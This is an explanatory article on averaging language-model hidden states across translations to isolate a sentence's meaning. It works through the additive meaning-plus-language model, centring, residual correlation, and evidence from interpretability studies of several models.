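# Averaging representations across translations to isolate meaning in language models

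## What does it mean to average a sentence over its translations?

Averaging over translations is a technique for studying what a language model's internal vectors encode. A researcher translates a sentence into several languages, runs the model on each version separately, records the vectors it computes, and takes their mean. The versions differ in vocabulary, grammar and sometimes script, but have roughly the same meaning. Averaging is meant to keep what the versions share and remove much of what is specific to any one language. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, call this mean a "semantic centroid". "Translation average" is a more neutral name because it doesn't assume that the vector captures semantics.

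The technique belongs to interpretability, a field in which researchers examine the internals of neural networks to try to work out how they function. A model's vectors are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Nobody designed one slot for a sentence's meaning and another for the fact that it is in German, so telling the two apart requires an indirect method.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the vector already there. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the step for token i at layer j as

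hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + fⱼ(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here h is the hidden state, the vector a model holds for one token after a given layer, and f is the layer's computation, usually attention, which moves information between token positions, followed by a small feedforward network. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A seven-token sentence in a 60-layer model has 420 hidden states, and a researcher can look at any of them.

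The inputs to f stop at token i, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. As a result, only the last token's hidden states can reflect the whole sentence.

The plus sign means that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Since the model builds its vectors by addition, it is at least reasonable to try taking them apart by subtraction.

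Some newer models don't fit this picture exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes widening the residual stream into several parallel streams. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and don't apply directly to such designs. The 2026 sentence experiments used the preceding model, DeepSeek-V3.

### From many hidden states to one vector

A sentence has one hidden state per token at each layer, and its translation usually has a different number of tokens. To average the two, a researcher first has to combine each sentence's hidden states into a single vector, which is called pooling. There are three common ways to do it.

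The simplest way to represent a sentence as a single vector is to keep only the last token's hidden state. That state can draw on all the earlier tokens, but the model also uses it to predict the next token, and any information stored only at earlier positions is lost.

Joining the hidden states end to end keeps all the vectors and their order, but the result is large, and two joined vectors can be compared only if they contain the same number of tokens. Acevedo and colleagues therefore used only the last three tokens of each sentence in their experiments on meaning, because their shortest sentences had three. Joining also matches tokens by position, so the third-last token of one sentence is compared with the third-last token of the other even if the two are unrelated.

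Averaging the hidden states gives a vector of the same size for any sentence. The average discards the position of each hidden state but keeps some information about word order, because attention has already mixed in the context. For example, the hidden states for "the dog bit the man" differ from those for "the man bit the dog".

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared the three methods in DeepSeek-V3, using English sentences from novels and their Italian translations, 40 to 80 tokens long. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour in one language and checked how near that neighbour was in the other. If the model places sentences by content, the neighbourhoods should match. They matched worst with the last token alone and best with the average over many tokens, and with every method the match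 was closest in the central layers. This suggests that information about content is spread over many tokens. But the test measures how well translations agree, which is not quite the same as how well a method preserves meaning. Averaging is the method most likely to blur who bit whom, which is also part of the meaning.

### Why all the vectors look alike

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

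cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that it typically lies between 0 and 1 for language models. Even two unrelated words do not score near 0.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early models. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer. Such vectors are called anisotropic, meaning they lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models and still found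 average similarities between random hidden states of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages overlap most.

A raw similarity score is therefore close to useless without a baseline. If a word's vectors in two contexts have a similarity of 0.95, but random pairs average 0.99, as in an example of Ethayarajh's, then the two occurrences are less alike than the average pair of random words.

Much of the effect seems to come from an offset that all the vectors share. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, almost all of it due to the 10 they have in common. Centring them by subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Centring is very important for translation averages, because averaging six vectors with the same offset leaves that offset intact. Without centring, the average for a sentence about rules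 will look much like the average for a sentence about foxes.

Even after centring, a few directions can dominate a measure of similarity. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Holmström and colleagues studied, two directions out of thousands account for 98 percent of the variation at the layer where languages overlap most. In layers like this, a simple classifier could not identify a text's language from the dominant directions, but it could from the remaining ones, with 96 to 99 percent accuracy. Two translations may therefore look nearly identical by a measure that depends mostly on the dominant directions, even though the model's representations still clearly distinguish their languages.

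### Information as a direction

Averaging and subtracting can isolate a piece of information only if the model stores it as a direction. A model encodes a feature linearly if moving a vector along some fixed direction changes that feature without changing the others. In the standard example, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces to work from 2013, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The difference acts as a gender direction, and subtracting it from "king" gives a vector close to "queen".

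*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the idea in a general form, writing a hidden state as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept it encodes. If the vector for a German sentence were just a meaning vector plus a German vector, we could separate the two with arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false, since several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. Averaging fails on such an arrangement because the mean of seven points spaced evenly round a circle is its centre, which does not represent any day. The weak version is hard to refute and therefore predicts little. Evidence that gender is linear in one model does not show that tense is, or that gender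 is linear in another model. Even the word analogies were unreliable. One well-known set of word vectors got 75 percent of them right on one test and under 30 percent on a larger one. Whether models store the meaning of a whole sentence linearly is a separate empirical question.

### The recipe

One of the sentences that Acevedo and colleagues used is "We must carefully observe the rules". Four of its translations are:

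- Spanish: "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas". There is no word for "we"; the verb ending supplies it.
- Italian: "Dobbiamo osservare attentamente le regole", built the same way.
- Turkish: "Kurallara dikkatle uymalıyız", three words, literally "to-the-rules with-care we-must-comply".
- German: "Wir müssen die Regeln sorgfältig beachten", with the main verb at the end.

The last two of the six languages are Chinese and Arabic. Language models produced the translations. For each language, a native or advanced speaker checked a random sample of at least 50, repeating the process until the whole sample was acceptable.

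The model then processes each version in a separate run, so that no version can influence the hidden states of another. The researcher picks a layer, the same one for every version, and pools the hidden states there into one vector per language. The last step is to add up the six vectors and divide by six:

T = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆) / 6

The translation average T has the same number of entries as each vector in the average, but generally no sentence in any language would produce it. Researchers leave the English original out so that they can test the average on a sentence that did not contribute to it. For single words the procedure is even simpler, since it only averages the hidden states of the word's last token in each language. Researchers can choose any layer, and they commonly repeat the procedure at every layer and compare the results.

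Translators sometimes have to choose one meaning of an ambiguous word, and the average then reflects that choice. English "observe" can mean to watch or to comply with, but the Turkish verb here means only to comply.

### What "meaning" stands for here

This procedure defines meaning as whatever translation preserves. Acevedo and colleagues don't offer this as a theory of meaning. They call their averages "proxies" for the meaning component of a sentence, which is a fair description. The definition is useful because a researcher can apply it without first settling what meaning is, which linguists and philosophers still disagree about.

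The definition assumes that parallel sentences differ only in information specific to their language, as *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) spells out. Real translations come close to this at best. The definition can also count too much as meaning, since features such as a full stop survive translation too. The 2025 comparison of pooling methods left out the last two tokens of every sentence for this reason, because they were always punctuation and made the vectors trivially similar. The definition is therefore provisional, and experiments need to determine how much besides meaning remains in the average.

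### Where the idea came from

Averaging sentences to isolate what they share began with syntax. In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) wanted to know which parts of GPT-2's vectors correspond to activity in the brains of people listening to stories. For a phrase such as "not very happy", they generated others with the same grammatical structure but unrelated content, such as "dimly so true", and averaged GPT-2's vectors for them. They assumed that each vector was a shared syntactic part plus a random remainder that averages to zero. A linear model could still predict parts of speech and the depth of the syntactic tree from the averages, but could no longer predict a word's frequency or semantic category. The researchers defined semantics as whatever in the vectors was not syntax.

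Averaging over translations reverses this design by holding the meaning fixed and varying the form. In 2024, Dumas and colleagues averaged single concepts, such as BOOK, over several languages. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) averages on a much coarser scale, over all the texts in a multilingual collection. This yields a single "content" vector, which the method then subtracts to leave a vector for each language. Acevedo and colleagues applied the procedure to individual sentences.

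Researchers have used the resulting vector in two ways. In removal, they delete the part of an English sentence's vector that lies along the translation average, then check whether what remains still resembles the vector of a paraphrase. If the resemblance drops more than it does when they remove the average of an unrelated sentence, the average contained something specific to that meaning. In insertion, they replace hidden states in a running model with averaged ones and observe the output. Removal can detect information that the model never uses. Insertion tests use directly, but a model that produces the right word may rely on only part of the average, so the test doesn't show what the rest contains.

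## Why would averaging cancel what belongs to one language?

The idea of averaging representations across translations comes from measurement. If an engineer records the same faint signal many times and averages the recordings, the signal remains while the noise shrinks, because the noise differs from one recording to the next. Translations resemble these recordings only in part, because whatever marks a vector as German may be the same in every German sentence, so it isn't noise. To work out what averaging does to it, we need a formula for what the vector contains.

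### The additive model

The simplest formula treats a vector as the sum of four parts:

vₛₖ = g + mₛ + aₖ + rₛₖ

Here vₛₖ is the pooled vector for sentence s in language k, at one layer.

- g is the overall mean, the average over every sentence in every language.
- mₛ is the meaning part, which is the same for all translations of sentence s.
- aₖ is the language vector, which is the same for all sentences in language k.
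- rₛₖ is the interaction residual, meaning whatever remains. It depends on the particular pairing of sentence and language. For example, if the Turkish vector for "We must carefully observe the rules" reflects the Turkish verb's narrower meaning, the effect belongs to this one sentence in Turkish, and neither the meaning part nor the Turkish language vector can account for it.

*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) proposed a two-part version for the early model multilingual BERT, with one part for the language and one for the meaning. Dumas and colleagues also considered two parts, and placed them in perpendicular subspaces so that either could change without the other. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026), Mathewson wrote out all four parts for 101 basic words in 135 languages, using the encoder of Meta's translation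 model NLLB-200.

A small table shows how to compute the parts. The numbers are invented, and each vector has just one entry.

| | German | Turkish | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about rules | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Sentence about a fox | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. The rules sentence averages 7, so its meaning part is +2. German averages 6, so its language vector is +1. Adding both to the overall mean gives 8, but the German entry for the rules sentence is 9, which leaves a residual of +1.

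Any table of numbers, even random ones, splits this way, so the split alone isn't evidence about a language model. The additive model is testable only if it adds a condition on the residuals, for instance that they are small. In Mathewson's data, the residuals made up about 30 percent of the variation.

### Averaging term by term

Averaging the vectors of one sentence over K languages gives

Tₛ = g + mₛ + ā + r̄ₛ

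where ā is the mean of the K language vectors and r̄ₛ is the mean of the sentence's K residuals. The meaning part comes through whole, because the sum contains it K times and the division by K undoes that. The overall mean also comes through whole.

The language vectors don't cancel either. They merge into ā, a blend of the K languages, which would be zero only if the chosen language vectors happened to sum to zero. But ā is the same for every sentence, so centring removes it. Subtracting the mean of all the translation averages takes out g and ā together and leaves

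mₛ + r̄ₛ

Centring would have removed the language vector even without translations, since subtracting the German mean from a set of German vectors is enough. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of this step in InternVL3.5, a model that handles images and text. Vectors for unrelated content in two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Subtracting each language's mean reduced this to 0.0006 and widened the gap in similarity between matching and unrelated content from 0.18 to 0.66.

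The offset is constant only if every sentence has translations into the same languages. If some sentences lack a Turkish version, their ā differs from that of the others, and the centred averages still partly depend on which languages went into them.

The researcher also has to subtract the right mean. For some measurements, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the mean of the English originals from the translation averages. In the additive model, that mean is g plus the English language vector, so subtracting it leaves the same constant, ā minus the English vector, in every average. Their control compares these averages with those of unrelated sentences, which contain the same constant, so it should largely offset the problem.

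### How far the residuals shrink

After centring removes the language vectors, averaging can reduce only the residuals. How much they shrink depends on how strongly they correlate across languages. Suppose they have variance σ² in each language and correlation ρ between any two languages. A positive ρ means that when the Spanish version of a sentence deviates in some direction, the Italian version tends to deviate the same way.

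The variance of a mean of K quantities is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by K². There are K variances of σ² each and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so

Var(r̄) = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

This is a standard result. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) proves it for repeated measurements in website experiments. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), which is about AI agents that debate each other, adds that ρ can stand for the average correlation when some pairs are more strongly correlated than others.

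Suppose the meaning part has variance 4, each language's residual has variance 3, and the two are uncorrelated. Meaning then accounts for 4/7 of the variance in a single centred translation, or 57 percent. Averaging six languages with uncorrelated residuals cuts the residual variance to 3/6 = 0.5 and raises meaning's share to 89 percent. If the residuals instead have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between languages, the residual variance falls only to 3 × (0.3 + 0.7/6) = 1.25, and meaning's share is 76 percent. At that correlation, adding more languages cannot bring the residual variance below 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

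| Languages averaged | Residual variance, ρ = 0 | Residual variance, ρ = 0.3 | Residual variance, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.43 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few languages. With ρ at 0.3, going from four languages to six raises the share of meaning only from 74 to 76 percent. Acevedo and colleagues observed a similar plateau when they built averages from one to six languages, trying several combinations for each number, and removed them from the representations of English sentences. The effect did not change significantly between four languages and six, so they concluded that adding more would not be worthwhile. That seems right, but the plateau doesn't show how pure the average is, because it fits every column of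 the table, including the one in which most of the residual variance remains however many languages are averaged.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For K languages with correlation ρ, that number is K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). Six languages are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, and to 1.5 if it is 0.6. Averaging six closely related languages can therefore leave more residual variance than averaging two unrelated ones. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Neighbouring societies that inherited a custom from the same ancestors aren't independent evidence about it.

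Some evidence suggests that related languages deviate together. Mathewson found that within groups such as the Romance or Slavic languages, the more two languages' words differ in sound, the further apart their vectors lie, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was still 0.57 for related languages with different scripts, such as Hindi and Urdu, so shared spelling can't be the whole explanation. But these distances mix language vectors with residuals, so they don't measure ρ directly.

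One pair of related languages weakens the cancellation only slightly. Acevedo and colleagues used six languages, including two Romance languages, Spanish and Italian. If the residuals for these two correlated at 0.6 and those for every other pair at 0.1, the remaining variance in the example would be 0.83, compared with 0.75 if every pair correlated at 0.1.

### What counts as meaning by default

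Correlated residuals behave as if each were a sum cₛ + uₛₖ, where cₛ is common to all translations of the sentence and uₛₖ is independent from one language to the next. With ρ at 0.3, cₛ has a variance of 0.9, which is the floor, and uₛₖ has a variance of 2.1. Averaging six languages divides the 2.1 by six, giving 0.35, but leaves the 0.9 unchanged, so the total is the 1.25 in the table.

Every translation of the sentence contains both the meaning part mₛ and the common piece cₛ. They appear in the data only as the sum mₛ + cₛ, and shifting any amount from one to the other would leave every vector unchanged. So no calculation on the translations' vectors can separate meaning from something else that all the translations share. A researcher can estimate the 0.35 from how much the translations disagree and correct for it, but no comparable correction exists for the 0.9.

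The calculation of the floor assumed that the meaning part was known. In practice, a researcher has only the table of vectors and computes the meaning part by averaging each sentence's vectors over the languages. In the example, those averages have a variance of 5.25 out of a total of 7, so the researcher would attribute 75 percent of the variance to meaning instead of the true 57 percent. The researcher can't detect this error from the computed residuals, which sum to zero for each sentence by construction because the common piece is already included in the meaning part.

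The same limit appears in machine learning theory. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that learn from altered copies of an image, such as crops or recoloured versions. It defines content as what always stays the same across copies, and style as what may change. It proves that, under certain conditions, training can produce a network whose output contains all of the content and nothing else. But under this definition, an object's colour counts as content if none of the alterations ever changes it.

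In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) extended the result to any number of views of the same thing and pointed out that what counts as content depends on which views are chosen. In their running example, one pair of views shares four hidden variables, but all four views share only two. Similarly, the Spanish, Italian and German versions of the rules sentence all contain a definite article, but the Turkish one doesn't. Averaging only the first three could therefore keep definiteness marking as if it were part of the meaning.

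Adding Turkish would only dilute that marking. If three out of four languages share a feature, a plain average keeps it at three-quarters strength, whereas the networks in these theorems learn to discard anything that isn't common to all the views. The proofs therefore support the definition of content behind translation averages, but they don't guarantee that averaging recovers it.

### When the assumptions fail

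The derivation assumes that each vector is the sum of its parts, that the residuals are only weakly correlated, that the translations are accurate and that the vectors have comparable lengths. Correlated residuals are the hardest failure to notice, because the average still changes little as languages are added and still distinguishes one sentence from another, even though it contains what the residuals share.

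A failure of additivity could do more visible damage. Suppose one entry of a model's representation is +2 for plural sentences in German and −2 in Turkish, with the signs reversed for singular sentences. The average is 0 for both plural and singular, so the distinction vanishes even though each language represents it clearly. More generally, if each language encoded meaning along its own directions, the centred averages would be short and hard to tell apart. Dumas and colleagues based an experiment on this idea. They reasoned that if concepts are entangled with languages, the average should be an incoherent mixture that the model can't use. This reasoning doesn't depend on their perpendicular subspaces, because centring removes a constant offset whatever its direction.

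If one translation out of six is wrong, the average contains five-sixths of the right meaning and one-sixth of another. The spot checks by Acevedo and colleagues can't rule this out, since finding no errors in a sample of 50 is still compatible with errors in up to about 6 percent of sentences. The researchers also asked for "plain and faithful" translations in five of the languages but allowed freer ones in Chinese. Isolated errors mostly weaken the average, but shared errors are worse because averaging preserves them as if they were meaning. All six versions came from the same English sentence, so if the translation models mistranslate an ambiguous word in the same way, the wrong sense becomes part of the extracted meaning.

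A plain mean also gives longer vectors more influence. If five vectors have length 1 and the sixth has length 10, the sixth has twice the weight of the other five combined, so the average mostly reflects that one language. Scaling the vectors to equal length before averaging prevents this, but centring should come first, because dividing each vector by its own length would turn the constant offset into a slightly different one for each sentence. Acevedo and colleagues scaled vectors to unit length when they measured distances, and clipped extreme entries because a few very large entries can dominate the rest.

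### Averages of neighbouring vectors

The additive model predicts that a translation average will resemble the representation of the English original, and that a language model can use the average in place of a real hidden state. But much weaker assumptions predict the same results. If a language model places the translations of a sentence near one another for any reason, their average lies among them and will probably work about as well as any of them.

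This can happen even when the encoding isn't linear. On the circle of weekdays, for example, the mean of six points close to Tuesday is still close to Tuesday. Or a model might convert every foreign sentence into something close to its English equivalent. The average would then be roughly an English vector, and it would pass many tests even if the model had no separate meaning part.

Some apparent evidence for a shared centre is just geometry. If K vectors of equal length all have cosine similarity c with one another, the similarity of each to their average is

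√[(1 + (K − 1)c) / K]

Six vectors with a similarity of 0.5 to one another have a similarity of 0.76 to their average. Even if their similarity to one another is 0, their similarity to the average is 0.41. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) reports that vectors from different languages lie closer to their centre than to one another, and rightly calls this only a "descriptive diagnostic", because the centre is computed from the same languages. Testing the average on the English original, which is not included in it, avoids this circularity but still doesn't show that meaning and language are separate parts.

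Additivity makes a stronger prediction than nearness. Apart from residuals, the step from the German vector to the Turkish one should be the same for every sentence, including sentences the researcher did not use to estimate it. But tests on differences need a baseline too. Mathewson measured how consistently the difference between two words points the same way across languages. Subtracting two words of one language cancels the language vector, and if the words are far apart in meaning, their difference is much larger than the residuals. Unrelated pairs such as "tree" and "red" averaged 0.86, compared with 0.82 for related pairs such as "man" and "woman". The related pairs scored higher only after Mathewson adjusted for the distance between the words.

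## Do a model's vectors really split into meaning plus language?

Mathewson's four-part split of word vectors lets us measure how much each part of the additive model contributes. The vectors come from the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model. The encoder reads the source text and passes vectors to a decoder, which writes the translation. Mathewson used a small version with 600 million parameters and twelve layers. The 101 concepts come from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words such as "water", "night" and "we" that languages rarely borrow from one another. Across 135 languages, they give 13,635 vectors.

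Mathewson ran each word through the encoder both alone and in the gap of the English sentence "I saw a ___ near the river", whatever language the word was in. He pooled only the word's own tokens, but in the sentence, attention had already mixed in information from the English words around them.

| Share of variance | Word alone | Word in English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning part (concept averages) | 44.7% | 64.4% |
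| Language vectors | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Interaction residual | 29.6% | 31.8% |

As a baseline, in a table of random vectors this size, concept averages and language vectors would each account for about 1 percent of the variance, and the residual for the other 98. In the encoder, concept averages and language vectors together account for 70 percent of the variance for words alone.

The 3.8 percent in the last column probably makes additivity look better than it is. Putting words from different languages in the same English sentence makes their vectors more alike, and real Turkish text doesn't have that English context. The figures for words alone are a fairer test, although an isolated word has no context to show which sense is meant.

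### The distance ratio

Mathewson also divided the average distance between the averages of different concepts, such as "water" and "red", by the average distance between versions of the same concept in different languages. Distance here is one minus the cosine similarity. For words alone, the ratio was 1.15, so changing the language moved a vector almost as far as changing the concept. After Mathewson subtracted each language's mean, the ratio rose to 2.46.

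He ran three checks. Shuffling the concept labels within each language gave a ratio of 1.01, which is what vectors with no shared meaning would produce. Subtracting only the overall mean gave 1.76, so the common offset explains part of the rise and the language vectors explain the rest. When he counted only pairs of languages with different scripts, the ratio rose from 1.15 to 2.60, which rules out shared spelling as the cause.

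After centring, arithmetic nearly fixes the ratio's numerator, the average distance between different concepts. If 101 vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average cosine similarity to one another is −0.01 and their average distance is 1.01, whatever they represent. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how close translations of the same word are, rather than how well the concepts separate. The denominator, the average distance between those translations, was 0.574 with the overall mean removed and 0.411 with each language's mean removed. The second figure corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.59.

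The variance shares imply almost the same number. Without the language vectors, meaning accounts for 44.7 of the remaining 74.3 percentage points, or 60 percent. The ratio therefore restates the split and shouldn't count as separate evidence for it.

### Why the residual matters

For words alone, the residual is larger than the language vectors. Subtracting the language mean from a single word's vector leaves a vector that is 60 percent meaning and 40 percent specific to that word in that language. If the residuals were uncorrelated across languages, averaging six languages would shrink the residual from 29.6 to 4.9 and raise meaning's share to 90 percent.

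Within a language, related concepts also tend to have slightly similar residuals. Mathewson found an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between the residuals of 15 related pairs of concepts, and zero for seven unrelated pairs, such as "tree" and "red". The highest value, 0.35, was for "man" and "woman". If a language's vector for "man" deviates from the additive model's prediction, its vector for "woman" tends to deviate in a similar direction. A single constant per language is therefore too coarse, because the offset varies somewhat with the topic. The comparison doesn't measure whether residuals are correlated between languages, which determines how much of them remains after averaging.

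Some concepts fit much better than others. To compare them, Mathewson put the words in the English sentence, removed the overall mean and the three most dominant directions, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of languages. The average across concepts was 0.58. "Night" scored highest at 0.91, and words for people (0.77) and nature (0.72) also scored high.

Pronouns and words like "this" averaged only 0.45. Languages divide these meanings differently, so there may be no single concept for the average to recover. Some languages, for example, have one "we" that includes the listener and another that doesn't. "Bark", "lie" and "fly" also scored low. Their English labels are ambiguous, so some of the translations may not name the same thing. The lowest-scoring word, "louse" at 0.12, is rare in the web text that translation models are trained on.

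Across 92 languages in Latin script, spelling accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences between concepts in this ranking. It may matter more for recent loanwords. Words like "coffee", "radio" and "internet" had a raw similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the basic list, and their spellings overlapped twice as much. A test set full of loanwords like these would make a model look more language-neutral than it is.

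All of this evidence comes from a translation encoder tested on single words, not from a chat model tested on sentences. The difference matters because NLLB's training favours vectors that one decoder can turn into any of 200 languages, which is about as strong a push towards a shared representation as a model could get. A chat model learns mainly by predicting the next token, so its vectors have to indicate which language comes next. Sentences also have grammar and word order, which differ between languages in ways that testing a list of nouns can't measure.

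### Whole sentences

The closest sentence-level counterpart is *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, which studies models that generate text one token at a time. It uses 4,146 English image descriptions, which GPT-5.5 translated into ten other languages. The researchers estimated each language's mean vector from half of the descriptions and subtracted it from the vectors of the other half. This tests additivity because the offset has to carry over to descriptions not used to estimate it.

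It did carry over. Centring widened the semantic margin, the gap in similarity between matching descriptions (translations of each other) and unrelated ones, from 0.18 to 0.66 in InternVL3.5-14B and from 0.09 to 0.69 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In InternVL, however, the similarity of matching descriptions fell from 0.83 to 0.67, and the margin grew only because the similarity of unrelated descriptions fell much further. A similarity of 0.67 means that about a third of the variance in a centred vector is not shared with its translation, which is close to the 40 percent for single words. Similarity to English was 0.72 for Spanish but only 0.56 for Hindi.

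These figures may be somewhat too high. The models processed each description as an answer about an image, and the image was the same in every language, so some of the agreement could come from the image rather than the text.

Text-only models give a less favourable result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems in eleven languages to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They subtracted each problem's vector in one language from its vector in another. This cancels the meaning part and leaves a difference of language vectors plus a difference of residuals. They then measured how much of the remainder lies along the directions in which the language means differ.

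If translating a maths problem only added a constant language offset to a model's vectors, that offset would account for 100 percent of the change. In the middle layers, where its share was lowest, it accounted for 24.0 to 44.8 percent depending on the model, so more than half of the change there was not a constant offset. Mathewson's figures for single words imply a share of 46 percent (25.7 out of 55.3), which roughly agrees.

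Punglia and colleagues probably lowered their result by using only the final token of the prompt, and by estimating the language means on competition problems but testing them on grade-school ones. But even the part of the difference that the means captured doesn't seem to be purely about language. In two of the four models, the directions along which the vectors varied most, chosen without language labels, captured slightly more of the difference than the language means did.

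The language vectors are not entirely independent of each other either. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examined 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models and found that the directions were largely separable, though deviations from this tracked how similar the languages are.

The language part never disappears from the raw vectors either. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 400,000 parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Even in the eighth of the model's sixteen layers, 98 to 99 percent of the sentences were closest to the mean of their own language. The paper concludes that language outweighs content at every layer, which I think is a stronger claim than the test supports.

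A small offset between languages is enough to put every sentence nearest to its own language's mean, even if the sentences vary widely in content, as long as that variation is small along the direction of the offset.

### Small parts with large effects

Variance shares measure the size of a vector's parts, but a small part can still have a large effect on what a model writes. In the vision-language study, the researchers pushed InternVL's hidden states away from the Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese mean and towards the English one. A push of about 0.3 percent of the vector's length, repeated through the middle layers, switched every response to English. The responses still mentioned about 54 percent of the objects in the images.

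The researchers then pushed in the opposite direction in later layers. This restored the original language in 70 to 100 percent of responses, but the share of objects mentioned fell to 8 percent, compared with 52 percent without intervention. They take this as a sign that a late correction can't recover what the earlier push changed. That may be right, but 54 percent of the Vietnamese responses were degenerate, so the second push may instead have impaired the model's ability to write coherently.

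The "butterfly effect" in the title is the hypothesis that the residuals, which are small language-specific deviations, may accumulate as a model writes and gradually pull the text away from the image, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. The distance between centred vectors in English and in the other languages grew more when the model wrote freely than when the researchers supplied a fixed text. Mentions of objects that weren't in the image also rose, from 1.4 percent in the first third of a response to 6.6 percent in the last. These trends don't show that one causes the other, since descriptions written freely in two languages also come to differ in content.

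An intervention gives better evidence. At every token, the researchers slightly shrank the part of the vector that languages did not share (the residual), while partly protecting directions that responded to the image. In InternVL, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 4.5 to 3.9 percent, a relative reduction of 14 percent. Equally strong changes in random directions produced a relative reduction of at most 2.7 percent. The residual therefore seems to affect what the model writes, although the benefit of shrinking it is modest.

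### Where in the network translations agree

How well the additive picture fits also depends on the layer. The neighbour test that Acevedo and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 gives a score for every layer, called Information Imbalance. It depends on how highly an English sentence's nearest neighbour ranks when the same sentences are ordered by distance in Italian. For N sentences, the measure is

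Δ(English → Italian) = 2 / (N − 1) × average rank

The measure is close to 0 if the neighbours match and about 1 if they are unrelated. With 1,001 sentences, an average rank of 50 gives 0.1.

The imbalance was high in the first layers, lowest in the middle layers and higher again towards the end, though lower at the last layer than at the first. Spanish, German, French and Dutch gave nearly the same curve as Italian. Hungarian gave the same shape, but with weaker agreement. Three Llama 3 models and Qwen3-8B also followed the pattern, with better agreement in the larger Llama models.

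Agreement with English was stronger for languages with more web content. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation between a language's share of websites and its lowest imbalance was −0.86 without Chinese and −0.56 with it. The researchers suspect their source underestimates how much Chinese text is online. If the trend is real, languages with little training data will tend to contribute noisier vectors to a translation average.

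English vectors predicted those of other languages better than the reverse in the later layers, but in the central layers prediction worked equally well both ways. The central-layer result is consistent with either a language-neutral representation or a model that converts everything into something like English.

Averaging over many tokens may have given the best agreement because different tokens hold different pieces of the meaning, or because they hold noisy copies of the same information and averaging reduces the noise. Another measurement suggests that copying is part of the reason. In the first layers, the last token's vector contained almost no information about the token five places earlier, but at 60 to 90 percent of the network's depth, tokens predicted one another well.

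As a control, Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the translations so that each sentence was paired with the wrong one. The imbalance was then about 1 at every layer, so the agreement depends on the correct pairing and not on the general shape of the vectors. However, shuffling also separates names and numbers that look the same in both languages, so these could still contribute to the agreement.

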